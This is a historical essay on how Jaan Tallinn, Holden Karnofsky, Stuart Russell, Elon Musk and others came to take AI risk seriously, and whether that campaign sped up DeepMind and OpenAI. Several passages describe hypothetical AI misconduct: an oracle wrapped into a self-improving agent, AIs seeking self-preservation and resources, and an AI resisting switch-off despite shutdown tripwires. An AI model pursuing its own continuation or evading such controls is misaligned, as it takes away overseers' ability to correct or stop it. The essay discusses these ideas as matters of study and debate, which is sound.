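Tallinn admitted he knew little about the institute's research. He thought its biggest contribution by far was pointing out the problem, and he wanted it to develop safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky said that developing such tools was like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who looks for a cure even if the timing is bad.

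Much of Tallinn's case depended on that estimate. Someone who sees at least a 10% chance of dying in a particular disaster will try things that may well fail, while someone without such a number will ask what else the money could do. Tallinn saw this and suggested that they spend a day going through all the evidence to try to bring their estimates closer together.

He also compared working on AI safety to trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei doubted that the comparison fitted at all. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and their attempts to defuse it might be the most likely thing to set it off. He thought the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what happened. Karnofsky was willing to assume that there was a bomb. But nobody on the call knew anything about bombs, and he thought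 people in that position could know too little to help even the bomb squad, and should work on other important problems.

Tallinn answered that intelligence was obviously explosive, because people had used it to disrupt the whole planet in 100,000 years. He thought that anyone who said the institute's work couldn't be useful had to prove it. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that AI will be powerful, but Amodei had doubted whether the institute was describing the problem correctly. Oddly, Tallinn relied on a metaphor here, though he distrusted metaphors in other people's arguments, and his listeners spent several minutes criticizing it.

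Amodei also suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might change everyone's idea of intelligent systems within a few years. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google, and expected more from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups. Both were partly right, since DeepMind, one of those start-ups, produced surprising results as part of Google, which bought it in 2014.

### An AI that only answers questions

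Most of the emails were about Karnofsky's question of why a very capable AI couldn't work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. The user would state a goal, and the program would use a fixed set of data to predict the result of each possible action, score the results and display the best plan. The user could then follow, change or ignore the plan. The program would have no goals of its own, so the institute's research on giving an AI good goals would be irrelevant.

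Tallinn first objected that the calculation itself might be dangerous, because a powerful system could seize resources to work out its answer. Karnofsky replied that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight without seizing anything or rewriting their own code. He said the same could happen with prediction if someone understood it well enough to program it. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered".

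The next day Tallinn had an answer. If the machine was too weak to predict the effects of changing its own code, he would not count it as a sudden leap beyond people. If it could predict them and made the changes, it was the self-improving AI he feared. If it could make the changes but didn't, it was unstable, because anyone could add a trivial program that repeatedly queried it for the next action and carried out the answer. He imagined such a program querying it for what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

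Both men conceded several points over the following weeks. Tallinn agreed that the answering machine was possible, that it would not need special safeguards to stop it improving itself, and that research on friendliness would probably not help much once it existed. Karnofsky agreed that it would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. He accepted that a simple added program would probably turn it into an AI that acts by itself, and that it might be able to improve its own code. Tallinn's estimate of at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades also sounded reasonable to him.

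They still disagreed about what people would do with the machine. Karnofsky expected developers to use it only as an adviser until they were very confident it could act safely. He argued that even a greedy owner would ask it for superweapons before letting it rewrite itself. Tallinn expected rival teams to feel enormous pressure to make their machines more powerful and keep them running as much as possible. Tallinn's prediction has proved more accurate, since companies now compete to sell AI agents that write code, use websites and act for their users with little supervision.

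Karnofsky also doubted that a machine could learn general intelligence by trial and error, because he thought it would need a perfect simulation of the world to practise in. He expected people to have to understand intelligence before they could build it. As evidence, he noted that people had written the best chess programs by hand, and that no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017, and developers now train language models whose workings they only partly understand. Karnofsky's second reason for doubting the institute has held up better. He thought people would have much better tools and knowledge by the time AGI was close, which would make the institute's early theories obsolete. Few of the methods that companies now use to make AI safer come from those theories.

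On 24 June Tallinn tried to state Karnofsky's position exactly. He wrote that Karnofsky was more than 99% sure that the first AGI would be an answering machine, *and* that it would have no harmful side effects, *and* that nobody would use it to build a different kind of AGI. Tallinn gave this combination less than a 10% chance just because it contained so many "ANDs", and probably less than 1% after considering the other evidence. Karnofsky said that the summary was close enough for the time being, but that he could make the same complaint about Tallinn's view, because it seemed to him that many questionable things had to be true together for the institute's work to be useful. Counting the ANDs could not settle which of them was right, since anyone can make a prediction sound unlikely by splitting it into enough parts.

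During the exchange, Karnofsky had said he would change his mind if somebody persuaded him on the substance or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I".

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

A year later his opinion of the institute was lower. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained to LessWrong readers why GiveWell did not recommend it. Amodei had commented on a draft. Even if the institute built an AI with friendly goals, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people checked the proof of its safety, Karnofsky thought that switching it on would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He thought a "tool" that gives advice would be much safer than an "agent" that acts, and that the institute was encouraging people to build agents. He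 therefore thought that if the institute's work affected the risk of extinction, it would increase the risk, though he expected it to have no effect.

Karnofsky also criticised the institute. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in a year when its budget was $541,080. Supporters had told him that Thiel and Kurzweil endorsed it, but he found no public statement in which either agreed with its specific views, and their talks at the Summits suggested that they disagreed. Others argued that even a tiny chance of saving the world made the institute the best charity. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leaders did too.

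Muehlhauser replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. He listed improvements it had made since September 2011, including a donor database, a strategic plan and several people watching the bank accounts. He said much of this came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He also admitted that when he joined as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

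Four years later, Karnofsky (2016) summarised his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, written for readers of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if the experts on AI did not support the institute, they probably had strong objections they were not bothering to state. He guessed that their objection was his own distinction between tools and agents.

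Karnofsky then moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked on AI. They told him that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the institute's worries or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss those worries. In January 2014 he met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, whom he had criticised, partly because they still could not tell what he thought about risks to humanity's survival (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014).

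Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly and carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it won praise from public figures, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and none of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong hidden objections did not exist and that no established field was studying the question.

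Some of Karnofsky's other reasons were technical. He had learned more about deep learning, in which large networks pick up patterns from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards through trial and error. He now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might find it very hard to understand how either worked. Tallinn had argued in 2011 that an AI that tries to get as much of something as possible is simpler to program than one that stops when it has enough, but Karnofsky had not found that kind of argument convincing. Karnofsky had also come to think better of effective altruists and of risky long-term projects, and MIRI had become better run.

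The book persuaded him, but mostly through what other readers said about it, since he had known its main claims for years. He changed his mind in the second of the two ways he had described to Tallinn, except that he found a lack of good objections rather than a consensus among experts. In 2015 he decided to help fund safety research through the Future of Life Institute, and in 2016 he called AI risk an outstanding opportunity for donors. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he has since joined Anthropic, where he works on the company's safety policy.

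### John Baez stays with the climate

John Baez, a mathematical physicist, seemed easier to win over. In 2010 he had given up his research on pure mathematics and quantum gravity to do something more practical, and he was interviewing people, including Yudkowsky, to help him decide what.

Baez understood the worry well. In Baez (2011), *This Week's Finds (Week 313)*, he pointed out that if cautious people avoid a dangerous field, the people left in it will be less cautious than average. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that calling a project dangerous could make it more attractive. He had met ambitious people who found it easier to think about destroying the world than about "never amounting to much of anything at all", so he wanted reckless AI projects to look stupid and low-status.

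Then Baez asked about his own plans. He expected a mass extinction to be painfully obvious by the end of the century, and he worried that AI might arrive too late to help. Yudkowsky told him that timing should not decide the question. He mentioned an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to save birds from oil ponds. They offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so people's feelings are a poor guide to how much good something does. He argued that the difference between saving 80% and 95% of species was small compared with the difference between a future with intelligent life and one without. Millions of people already worked on the environment and almost nobody on Friendly AI, so one more person would matter far more to Friendly AI. He did not know exactly what Baez should do with his life, but he was willing to say "not environmentalism".

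Baez replied "Ably argued!" and ended the interview. When a LessWrong reader assumed that he had gone back to his usual work, Baez objected in the comments on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* that the interview had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense" and in favour of something new that used his 40 years of mathematics. Yudkowsky had changed how Baez worked on the environment but had not got him to work on AI.

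Baez explained that he might prefer a high chance of doing a little good to a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount, and that neither choice was irrational. In *John Baez on Charity*, he wrote that if he had to give away $100,000, he would probably choose Médecins Sans Frontières, which is open about its finances and does what it sets out to do. He thought some riskier charities would probably do more good on average, but he had not spent the time needed to find one he trusted. He added that averages matter less to someone who can bet only once than to someone who makes the same small bet many times.

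LessWrong readers called this last point confused, and they were mostly right. In the standard theory, anyone who chooses consistently acts as if they were maximising the average value of something, called utility, even when making a single large bet. Baez conceded that he had put it badly, but answered that the theory assumes a list of options that a person can rank, which nobody changing careers has. It is harder to answer his simpler reason, that when the chance of success is tiny and nobody can measure it, an estimate can easily be a thousand times too high. One reader suspected that people find it easier to imagine ever larger benefits than ever smaller probabilities.

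Another reader thought "AI or environmentalism" was about the worst possible way to frame the choice. That seems right, since Yudkowsky was talking to a man who had just started a climate project. But two readers said the interviews had convinced them more than anything Yudkowsky had written before, so he may have done better with the audience than with the man himself.

Baez does criticise AI today, but for other reasons. In Baez (2026), *Interview with Micah Zarin*, he regrets forgetting to say that AI wastes energy, that companies hope to use it to lay people off, and that oligarchs use it to extract money from everyone.

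### Alexander Kruel writes to the experts

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member, could not tell whether Yudkowsky knew what he was talking about, so from 2011 he emailed a short list of questions to AI researchers and other academics. He asked when they expected AI to be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and how much harder it would then be to build something substantially better. He also asked how likely such an AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, how important it was to study the risks first, and what probability they gave to badly made AI driving humanity extinct.

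AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports answers from 37 experts. Among the 20 who gave full forecasts, the median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. Most respondents nevertheless found extinction implausible. The roboticist Brandon Rohrer put it below 1%, and the AI researcher Pat Hayes answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer, an exception, was certain that people would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

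Many of these experts expected AI within a few decades but did not believe that it would kill anyone. Most were not dismissing the danger on the grounds that AI was centuries away, so an advocate who spent a meeting on forecasts of when it would arrive would not have addressed their doubts.

Some LessWrong members wished that Kruel had never sent his letters. One complained that they looked "crankish", and that a list of absurd-sounding claims with no argument connecting them would prejudice researchers against the subject. Kruel replied that he had asked for advice on the questions and improved them, that Muehlhauser had listed the interviews among useful jobs for volunteers, and that nobody could ask about this without sounding "a bit wacky". His critics had a point about the question on extinction. Kruel defined badly made AI as self-modifying AGI that nobody has proved safe. Researchers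 almost never prove their programs safe, so he was in effect asking them how likely their own field was to kill everyone. He offered background reading only to those who wanted it. The answers are therefore good evidence of what experts thought before they heard the argument, but not of whether it would have persuaded them.

The AGI researcher Pei Wang did hear the argument. He had told Kruel that it made little sense to talk about "probability" here, and in 2012 he debated the subject with Muehlhauser in a written dialogue. Wang held that what an intelligent system comes to want depends on its experience as well as its design, so nobody can prove in advance that it will stay friendly. Onlookers could understand this immediately, but they needed to have read a good deal already to follow Muehlhauser's side. One LessWrong reader had the disconcerting impression that Wang was politely calling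 them crackpots. Publishing the debate was honest, but it also presented Wang's objections to the institute's own audience.

### What separated Tallinn from the others

Tallinn had spent most of a year on the subject, while most of Kruel's experts had probably spent an hour. But Baez had been interested in the possibility of a singularity since about 1980 and had read most of the institute's material, and Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Kruel told Baez that either the case was weak or a world-class mathematician had failed to understand it in 30 years. Another possibility is that someone can understand an argument, think it has some merit and still think other things are more worth their time.

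Unlike Karnofsky, Tallinn also did not assume that an idea with little expert support must be wrong. Karnofsky writes that he had expected ideas with so little acceptance to be "that way for a reason". A better explanation of self-improving AI could do little to change his mind, because he thought someone better qualified had already refuted the idea.

Trust mattered too. Tallinn came to like the institute's staff and, as a fellow programmer, vouched for their intelligence. When Karnofsky met them, he thought they overestimated their own abilities, partly because they seemed to believe they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Kruel was a stranger to his experts and told them that he represented no publication or university.

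Finally, Tallinn had money, free time and no other cause. Karnofsky ran GiveWell, which recommended charities with proven results, and he began to study the institute seriously only in 2011, when GiveWell was planning to consider riskier projects. Like Tallinn in 2007, Baez was free to choose new work in 2010, but he told Physics Forums that global warming had by then struck him as "a huge wave crashing down on our civilization". He started his climate project that year, a year before his interview with Yudkowsky appeared.

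## How did Hawking, Musk and Gates come to speak about AI risk?

Tallinn ignored credentials when he judged an argument, but he noticed that almost all influential people relied on them. He told a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 that hardly any of them except Thiel had paid attention to Yudkowsky's arguments. He had concluded that the arguments needed "reputational support" from someone respected who could repeat them to people who judge an argument by its source. He was respected as a founding engineer of Skype, so he began giving talks around the world, which he called "a fairly uphill battle".

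He often started by asking people whether they had children and whether they could program. Parents find it hard to say that humanity may not deserve to survive, since their children are part of it. Programmers know that a computer does exactly what they tell it to do, which is almost never what they wanted. He gave them an example from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. If someone programs a self-driving car to reach its destination as quickly as possible, the passengers will arrive covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters. Telling the car to obey the speed limit wouldn't help much, because it would still accelerate and brake as hard as it could.

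### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011, Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, who asked what he was working on. Tallinn replied that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013) writes in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he already knew about the idea of an intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with "feet so firmly on the ground in the software business".

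This is the best evidence that Tallinn's method worked, because Price said he already knew the argument and that only the person making it was new to him. Tallinn's reputation got Price to look at the question, and Price then worked out his own answer. He argued that human intelligence has been roughly constant for thousands of years and that biology limits it, since a brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy. Machines would not have those limits. Price ended up less pessimistic than Tallinn had been in the taxi, but he saw no good reason to be confident that people would come through the change reasonably well.

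Price was about to take up a professorship at Cambridge, where he knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. Rees was already warning that technology might threaten humanity's survival, though he talked mostly about biotechnology. He needed little persuading, so Price offered to introduce him to Tallinn, acting as "a kind of catalyst". Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, where colleagues queued up to thank him for Skype, which they used to keep in touch with their grandchildren.

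In November 2012 the three men announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, before it had premises or long-term funding. In their launch statement, which The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* reproduces, they said they wanted to use a little of Cambridge's brainpower and scientific reputation to help keep humanity alive. Tallinn said later that the name, the university and the distinguished advisers "pretty much took care of the reputational problem". He joked that the centre's main contribution was a standard answer to the question "existential risks? says who?"

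The centre's broad subject made it easier for scientists to join, but it also meant that they could fully support the centre without being allies on AI. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that he was most worried about deadly designer bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched.

### Stuart Russell and the *Transcendence* article

Russell joined the centre's advisory board, and his support was harder for AI researchers to dismiss because he was one of them. He had already considered the question in the 1990s. In a report of one of Russell's talks, Chace notes that the last chapter of Russell's 1990s textbook was called "What if we succeed?" In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", which left him with the impression that most of the field didn't care about the long-term effects of its work.

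According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell thought the case for waiting was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because many areas of AI were now advancing quickly and companies could earn billions from small improvements. He did not credit any advocate with persuading him, but he knew Bostrom's work and used Bostrom's example of an AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips with disastrous results.

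Russell has also described a more personal moment. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, he was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that people should build AI to support moments like that one. This differed from starting with an objective to give the machine. De Quetteville, who interviewed him, writes that Russell came to believe the entire field had made a profoundly dangerous mistake.

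Russell told GiveWell why his colleagues resisted the topic of AI risk. It had long been associated with science fiction and with people on the fringe of AI who usually lacked technical credentials. Researchers sometimes took warnings as an attack on their field by people afraid of technology, and thinking about distant risks would take time away from current projects. Russell argued that society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe, so researchers who wanted the benefits had good reason to work on the risks.

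That May, Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, wrote a newspaper article called *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014). They used a new Johnny Depp film to introduce the subject. They argued that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles to compute better than a brain does, and that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last. They said people were treating AI roughly as if aliens had sent word that they would arrive in a few decades and humanity had replied, "OK, call us when you get here". They wrote that little serious research on the subject was going on outside four non-profit institutes: the Cambridge centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

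The newspaper described the four men by their university posts, books and prizes. The Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) added that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and so had Tallinn, as Kahn (2020) mentions in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*. Most of the four therefore belonged to a network that Tallinn had helped to build, but a reader could easily have thought that four eminent scientists had noticed the same danger separately. That doesn't make the article wrong, and Russell knew the field as well as anyone, but Hawking's brilliance in physics was little evidence that he was right about AI.

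### What *Superintelligence* added

Bostrom's book came out a few months later and became a bestseller. Most of its ideas had circulated for years among the Extropians and on Yudkowsky's blog. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) writes that the book's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic thought.

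Two of its claims matter most for the case that AI is dangerous by default. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an AI as intelligent as Einstein could in principle want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that AIs with very different final goals would probably find the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Together, the two theses turn stories like Minsky's, about an AI that wipes people out to finish a proof, into a general argument.

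Bostrom also gave a formula for how fast an AI might improve, which divides the effort put into improving it by the difficulty of doing so. The developers supply the effort at first, but after a "crossover point" the AI supplies most of it, and an intelligence explosion could follow.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for an academic journal, Brundage (2015) judged that the book had decisively refuted the view that people could keep ignoring the subject. Brundage was less impressed by its practical advice. For example, Bostrom wanted AI projects to collaborate but did not say how to get competing companies to do so. The review also reports objections to the formula. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. Hanson sees intelligence as a collection of separate skills, so he argued that there is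 no one place to improve it and no plausible way for a single project to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

AI researchers mostly dismissed the risk, including Bengio, who has since changed his mind. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher said he didn't worry about it for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier of Microsoft told Khatchadourian that the discussion was really about religion. Brundage thought that many published rebuttals missed the point because they listed things that existing AI could not do. Bostrom had claimed that making dangerous machines safe might be hard enough to justify starting decades in advance, not that such machines were close. The rebuttals are also out of date, since they relied on the limits of systems that could barely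 guide a robot to open a door.

### Elon Musk and Bill Gates

Musk heard the warning from someone who was building AI. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, says that Musk met DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and invited him to his rocket factory. There, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war or an asteroid ruined the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, because machines could surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. The example was well suited to Musk because a Mars colony might not protect people from a superintelligent machine, which could presumably build rockets too.

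Musk promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it. Tallinn had done much the same a year earlier. He had approached Hassabis after a talk in early 2011, invested in the company and joined its board. Tallinn called this approach "invest-to-be-heard", which meant buying a stake in a start-up so that he could hang around in its kitchen and talk about safety to anyone who would listen. He later repeated it with another AI company, Vicarious.

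It is hard to trace Musk's concern about AI back through Hassabis to Tallinn, because DeepMind's founders probably didn't need Tallinn to tell them about the danger. Shane Legg, the company's other well-known founder, had been arguing about Friendly AI with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hassabis had, however, heard Tallinn's case before the canteen conversation, and Tallinn says that the DeepMind team responded well to it.

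Musk's small stake in DeepMind gave him little control over the company. At the end of 2013 he heard that Google was about to buy it, and he and the investor Luke Nosek tried and failed to raise enough money to stop the sale. Google's co-founder Larry Page, who did not share Musk's worries, agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. The council met once, and Musk decided it was worthless.

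Musk had already been worried about AI for about two years when *Superintelligence* appeared. In August 2014 he promoted the book on Twitter, writing that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 he promised $10 million for safety research, and in May he used a private meeting with President Obama to explain the risk and suggest regulation. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but he realised that Obama would not act. Later that year Musk co-founded OpenAI.

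Musk has since told the story differently. In April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that his concerns had crystallised at a meeting with Page in 2015, according to Fortune (2026). A conversation that year may have hardened his views, but it can't have started his worry, because he had already announced it on Twitter. He also had a reason to stress Page's role in court, since he was telling the jury that he had helped found OpenAI to keep AI out of the wrong hands.

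Bill Gates also recommended *Superintelligence*. During a talk in China, he said he disagreed with people who thought AI was not a problem, and asked, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" His support was useful because a co-founder of Microsoft was hard to dismiss as someone afraid of computers. He seems not to have given money or working time to the cause afterward, though he signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

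These endorsements soon became a reason for other people to pay attention. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, quotes the description of a public lecture that Russell gave for the Cambridge centre that spring. The description opens with the "dire warnings" in the news from Hawking, Musk and Gates and asks whether people should be concerned. In 2011 Tallinn had been lending his name to arguments by little-known people, but four years later a professor could introduce the subject with three of the most famous names in science and business. The endorsements did not make the argument stronger, because Musk and Gates had both recommended the same book.

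### The Puerto Rico conference

Tegmark thought that AI researchers and the outsiders worried about AI were barely speaking. In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, he says that some researchers hadn't thought about the question and others feared that the worriers would damage their funding. Each side thought the other was crazy or reckless. So he invited both to Puerto Rico for three days in January 2015. His invitation paired a photograph of a man digging his car out of deep snow with one of the hotel's beach, and asked where the reader would rather be on that date.

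The AI researchers at the conference included Russell, Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky, Soares, Bostrom and Musk, who were worried about AI risk, also attended, along with some possible funders. Tallinn said that DeepMind had been "instrumental" in organising the event. No reporters attended and nobody recorded the discussions, so researchers could admit to some concern without being quoted in the press. According to the podcast, people who had thought each other crazy talked over lunch and wine and found each other much more reasonable than they had expected. This account may be too favourable, since it comes from the organiser and an invited guest who had wanted such a meeting for years, but reports from the conference also helped change Karnofsky's mind.

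In his own speech, which the Future of Life Institute later put online, Tallinn told the researchers to retire about a dozen bad arguments that their colleagues used, such as the claim that people have always predicted the end of the world. He pointed out that physicists on the Manhattan Project had investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and that nobody would call them religious cranks. But he also compared AI to a rocket, whose builders should first maximise acceleration and only gradually make steering their main concern. AI developers could agree to that without slowing down yet.

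At the end of the conference, Musk stood up and promised his $10 million. The Future of Life Institute ran the grant programme, and about 300 research groups had applied by the end of March, according to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. This suggests that plenty of researchers were willing to be associated with safety work once somebody would pay for it, though it doesn't show that they had become worried about extinction, since money attracts applicants whatever they believe. Brundage reports that $1.5 million went to a centre led by Bostrom.

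### A letter that almost anyone could sign

Russell also drafted an open letter and was the first to sign it, as described in the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). The letter recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and stated, "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Many of the guests in Puerto Rico signed it, as did DeepMind and Vicarious. Thousands of others followed, including leading AI researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

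Some people who were already worried thought this was too mild. A master's student in AI at the University of Montreal told colleagues that the list of research priorities published with the letter failed to convey the urgency of the problem, probably on purpose, to gain wider support. The student thought the field needed to refocus radically on safety, not just do some more research, and that political change mattered even more, because companies and governments would want the immediate benefits of AI whatever the long-term risk. Further on, the list did warn that an AI trying to complete a task would have a reason to avoid being switched off, and that nobody yet knew how to prevent this.

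The case for mild wording rests on what Russell had told GiveWell a year earlier. If researchers hear a warning as an attack on their field, a letter that mentions extinction will mostly be signed by people outside the field, who couldn't do the research. The Last Invention supports this, saying that much of the taboo faded once researchers saw that AI safety could mean technical work as well as calls to stop.

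The letter's mild wording was probably the right choice in 2015, when the field had few researchers and little money. But it meant that advocates could infer almost nothing about a person's views from their signature. Anyone who sells AI wants it to do what people want, so a researcher could sign sincerely while thinking that Bostrom's book was nonsense. An advocate who counted the thousands of signatories as people worried about AI risk would have badly overestimated how many allies the cause had.

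### How far each of them went

On the five levels of response, from interest to a change in one's own conduct, the people in this story had reached the following points by the end of 2015:

| Person | Highest level | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Huw Price | 4: working time | Co-founded the Cambridge centre |
| Martin Rees | 4: working time | Co-founded the centre, though biotechnology got most of his attention |
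| Max Tegmark | 4: working time | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute and organised the conference |
| Stuart Russell | 4: working time | Drafted the open letter, lectured and advised the centre |
| Elon Musk | 4: money | Gave $10 million for safety research |
| Stephen Hawking | 3: public endorsement | Co-wrote the 2014 article and lent his name to the centre's board |
| Frank Wilczek | 3: public endorsement | Co-wrote the 2014 article |
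| Bill Gates | 3: public endorsement | Recommended the book and criticised people who saw no problem |

Russell arguably reached the fifth level the following year, when he founded a research centre at Berkeley to work on the mistake he thought his field had made. Musk is harder to place because he changed his conduct over AI risk more than anyone else in the table, but did so by starting companies that build AI, first OpenAI and then xAI in 2023. He has also not always welcomed the same worry in others. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee testified at the 2026 trial that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety. Yet in 2023, after weeks of public attacks from Musk, Altman told an interviewer that he thought Musk "does really care" about what AI will do to humanity.

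## Did winning over technologists speed up AI development?

Critics of the campaign to win over technologists say that it backfired by convincing rich and talented people that AI would be enormously powerful, which led some of them to build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made a similar claim, but as praise. In February 2023 he posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind find money when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a *New York Times* profile, Altman also said that Yudkowsky had played a critical part in OpenAI's founding and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for all this.

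Altman was probably teasing, since the prize would be for speeding up a technology that Yudkowsky wants to shut down. But he also thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve gradually, so that people could adjust to each step. Gradual improvement now looks doubtful. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI.

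### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had worked for Goertzel's AI company as a young man. After hearing Yudkowsky give a talk about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, he began to take the idea seriously. In his 2011 answers to Kruel's questions, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". By then he had been running DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI, for about a year.

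Yudkowsky also helped DeepMind find money. Legg and Demis Hassabis came to the Singularity Summit in 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose fund invested about $2.25 million and became DeepMind's first major backer. Tallinn's fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, though he sometimes gets part of the credit or blame for getting it funded. He wanted the founders to listen to him about safety, but an investor with 1% can't block a sale or choose what the researchers work on, so his influence depended on the founders' goodwill.

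The charge fits Thiel best. He funded both the institute's warnings and DeepMind's research in the same years, which makes sense for someone who mainly wanted technology to move faster. The charge doesn't fit Legg, who worked to build AI even though he thought it might be the greatest danger of the century.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked that Google not use their technology for military purposes and that an outside board oversee any AGI. That board, the safety council, met once. The founders then negotiated for years to get a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and in 2025 it dropped its public promise to keep its AI out of weapons. The founders' personal influence has lasted longer than their contract terms, since Hassabis now oversees Google's AI work.

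### OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had concluded that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory that would try to create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all." That December, he and Altman announced OpenAI with several co-founders. Thiel was among those who pledged it money.

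Musk had been talking about the dangers of AI for more than a year, and in February 2015 Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both men accepted that AI was powerful and dangerous, and concluded that they should build it before somebody worse did.

Advocates had partly taught technologists to think this way. The Singularity Institute had spent its first decade planning to build the first superhuman AI itself, for the same reason. If whoever builds it first will decide humanity's future, then any ambitious person who trusts himself more than his rivals has a reason to try to build it first. Yudkowsky saw the problem once OpenAI existed, and has said that its launch wrecked a growing spirit of cooperation between the people working on AI and made them compete over who would own it.

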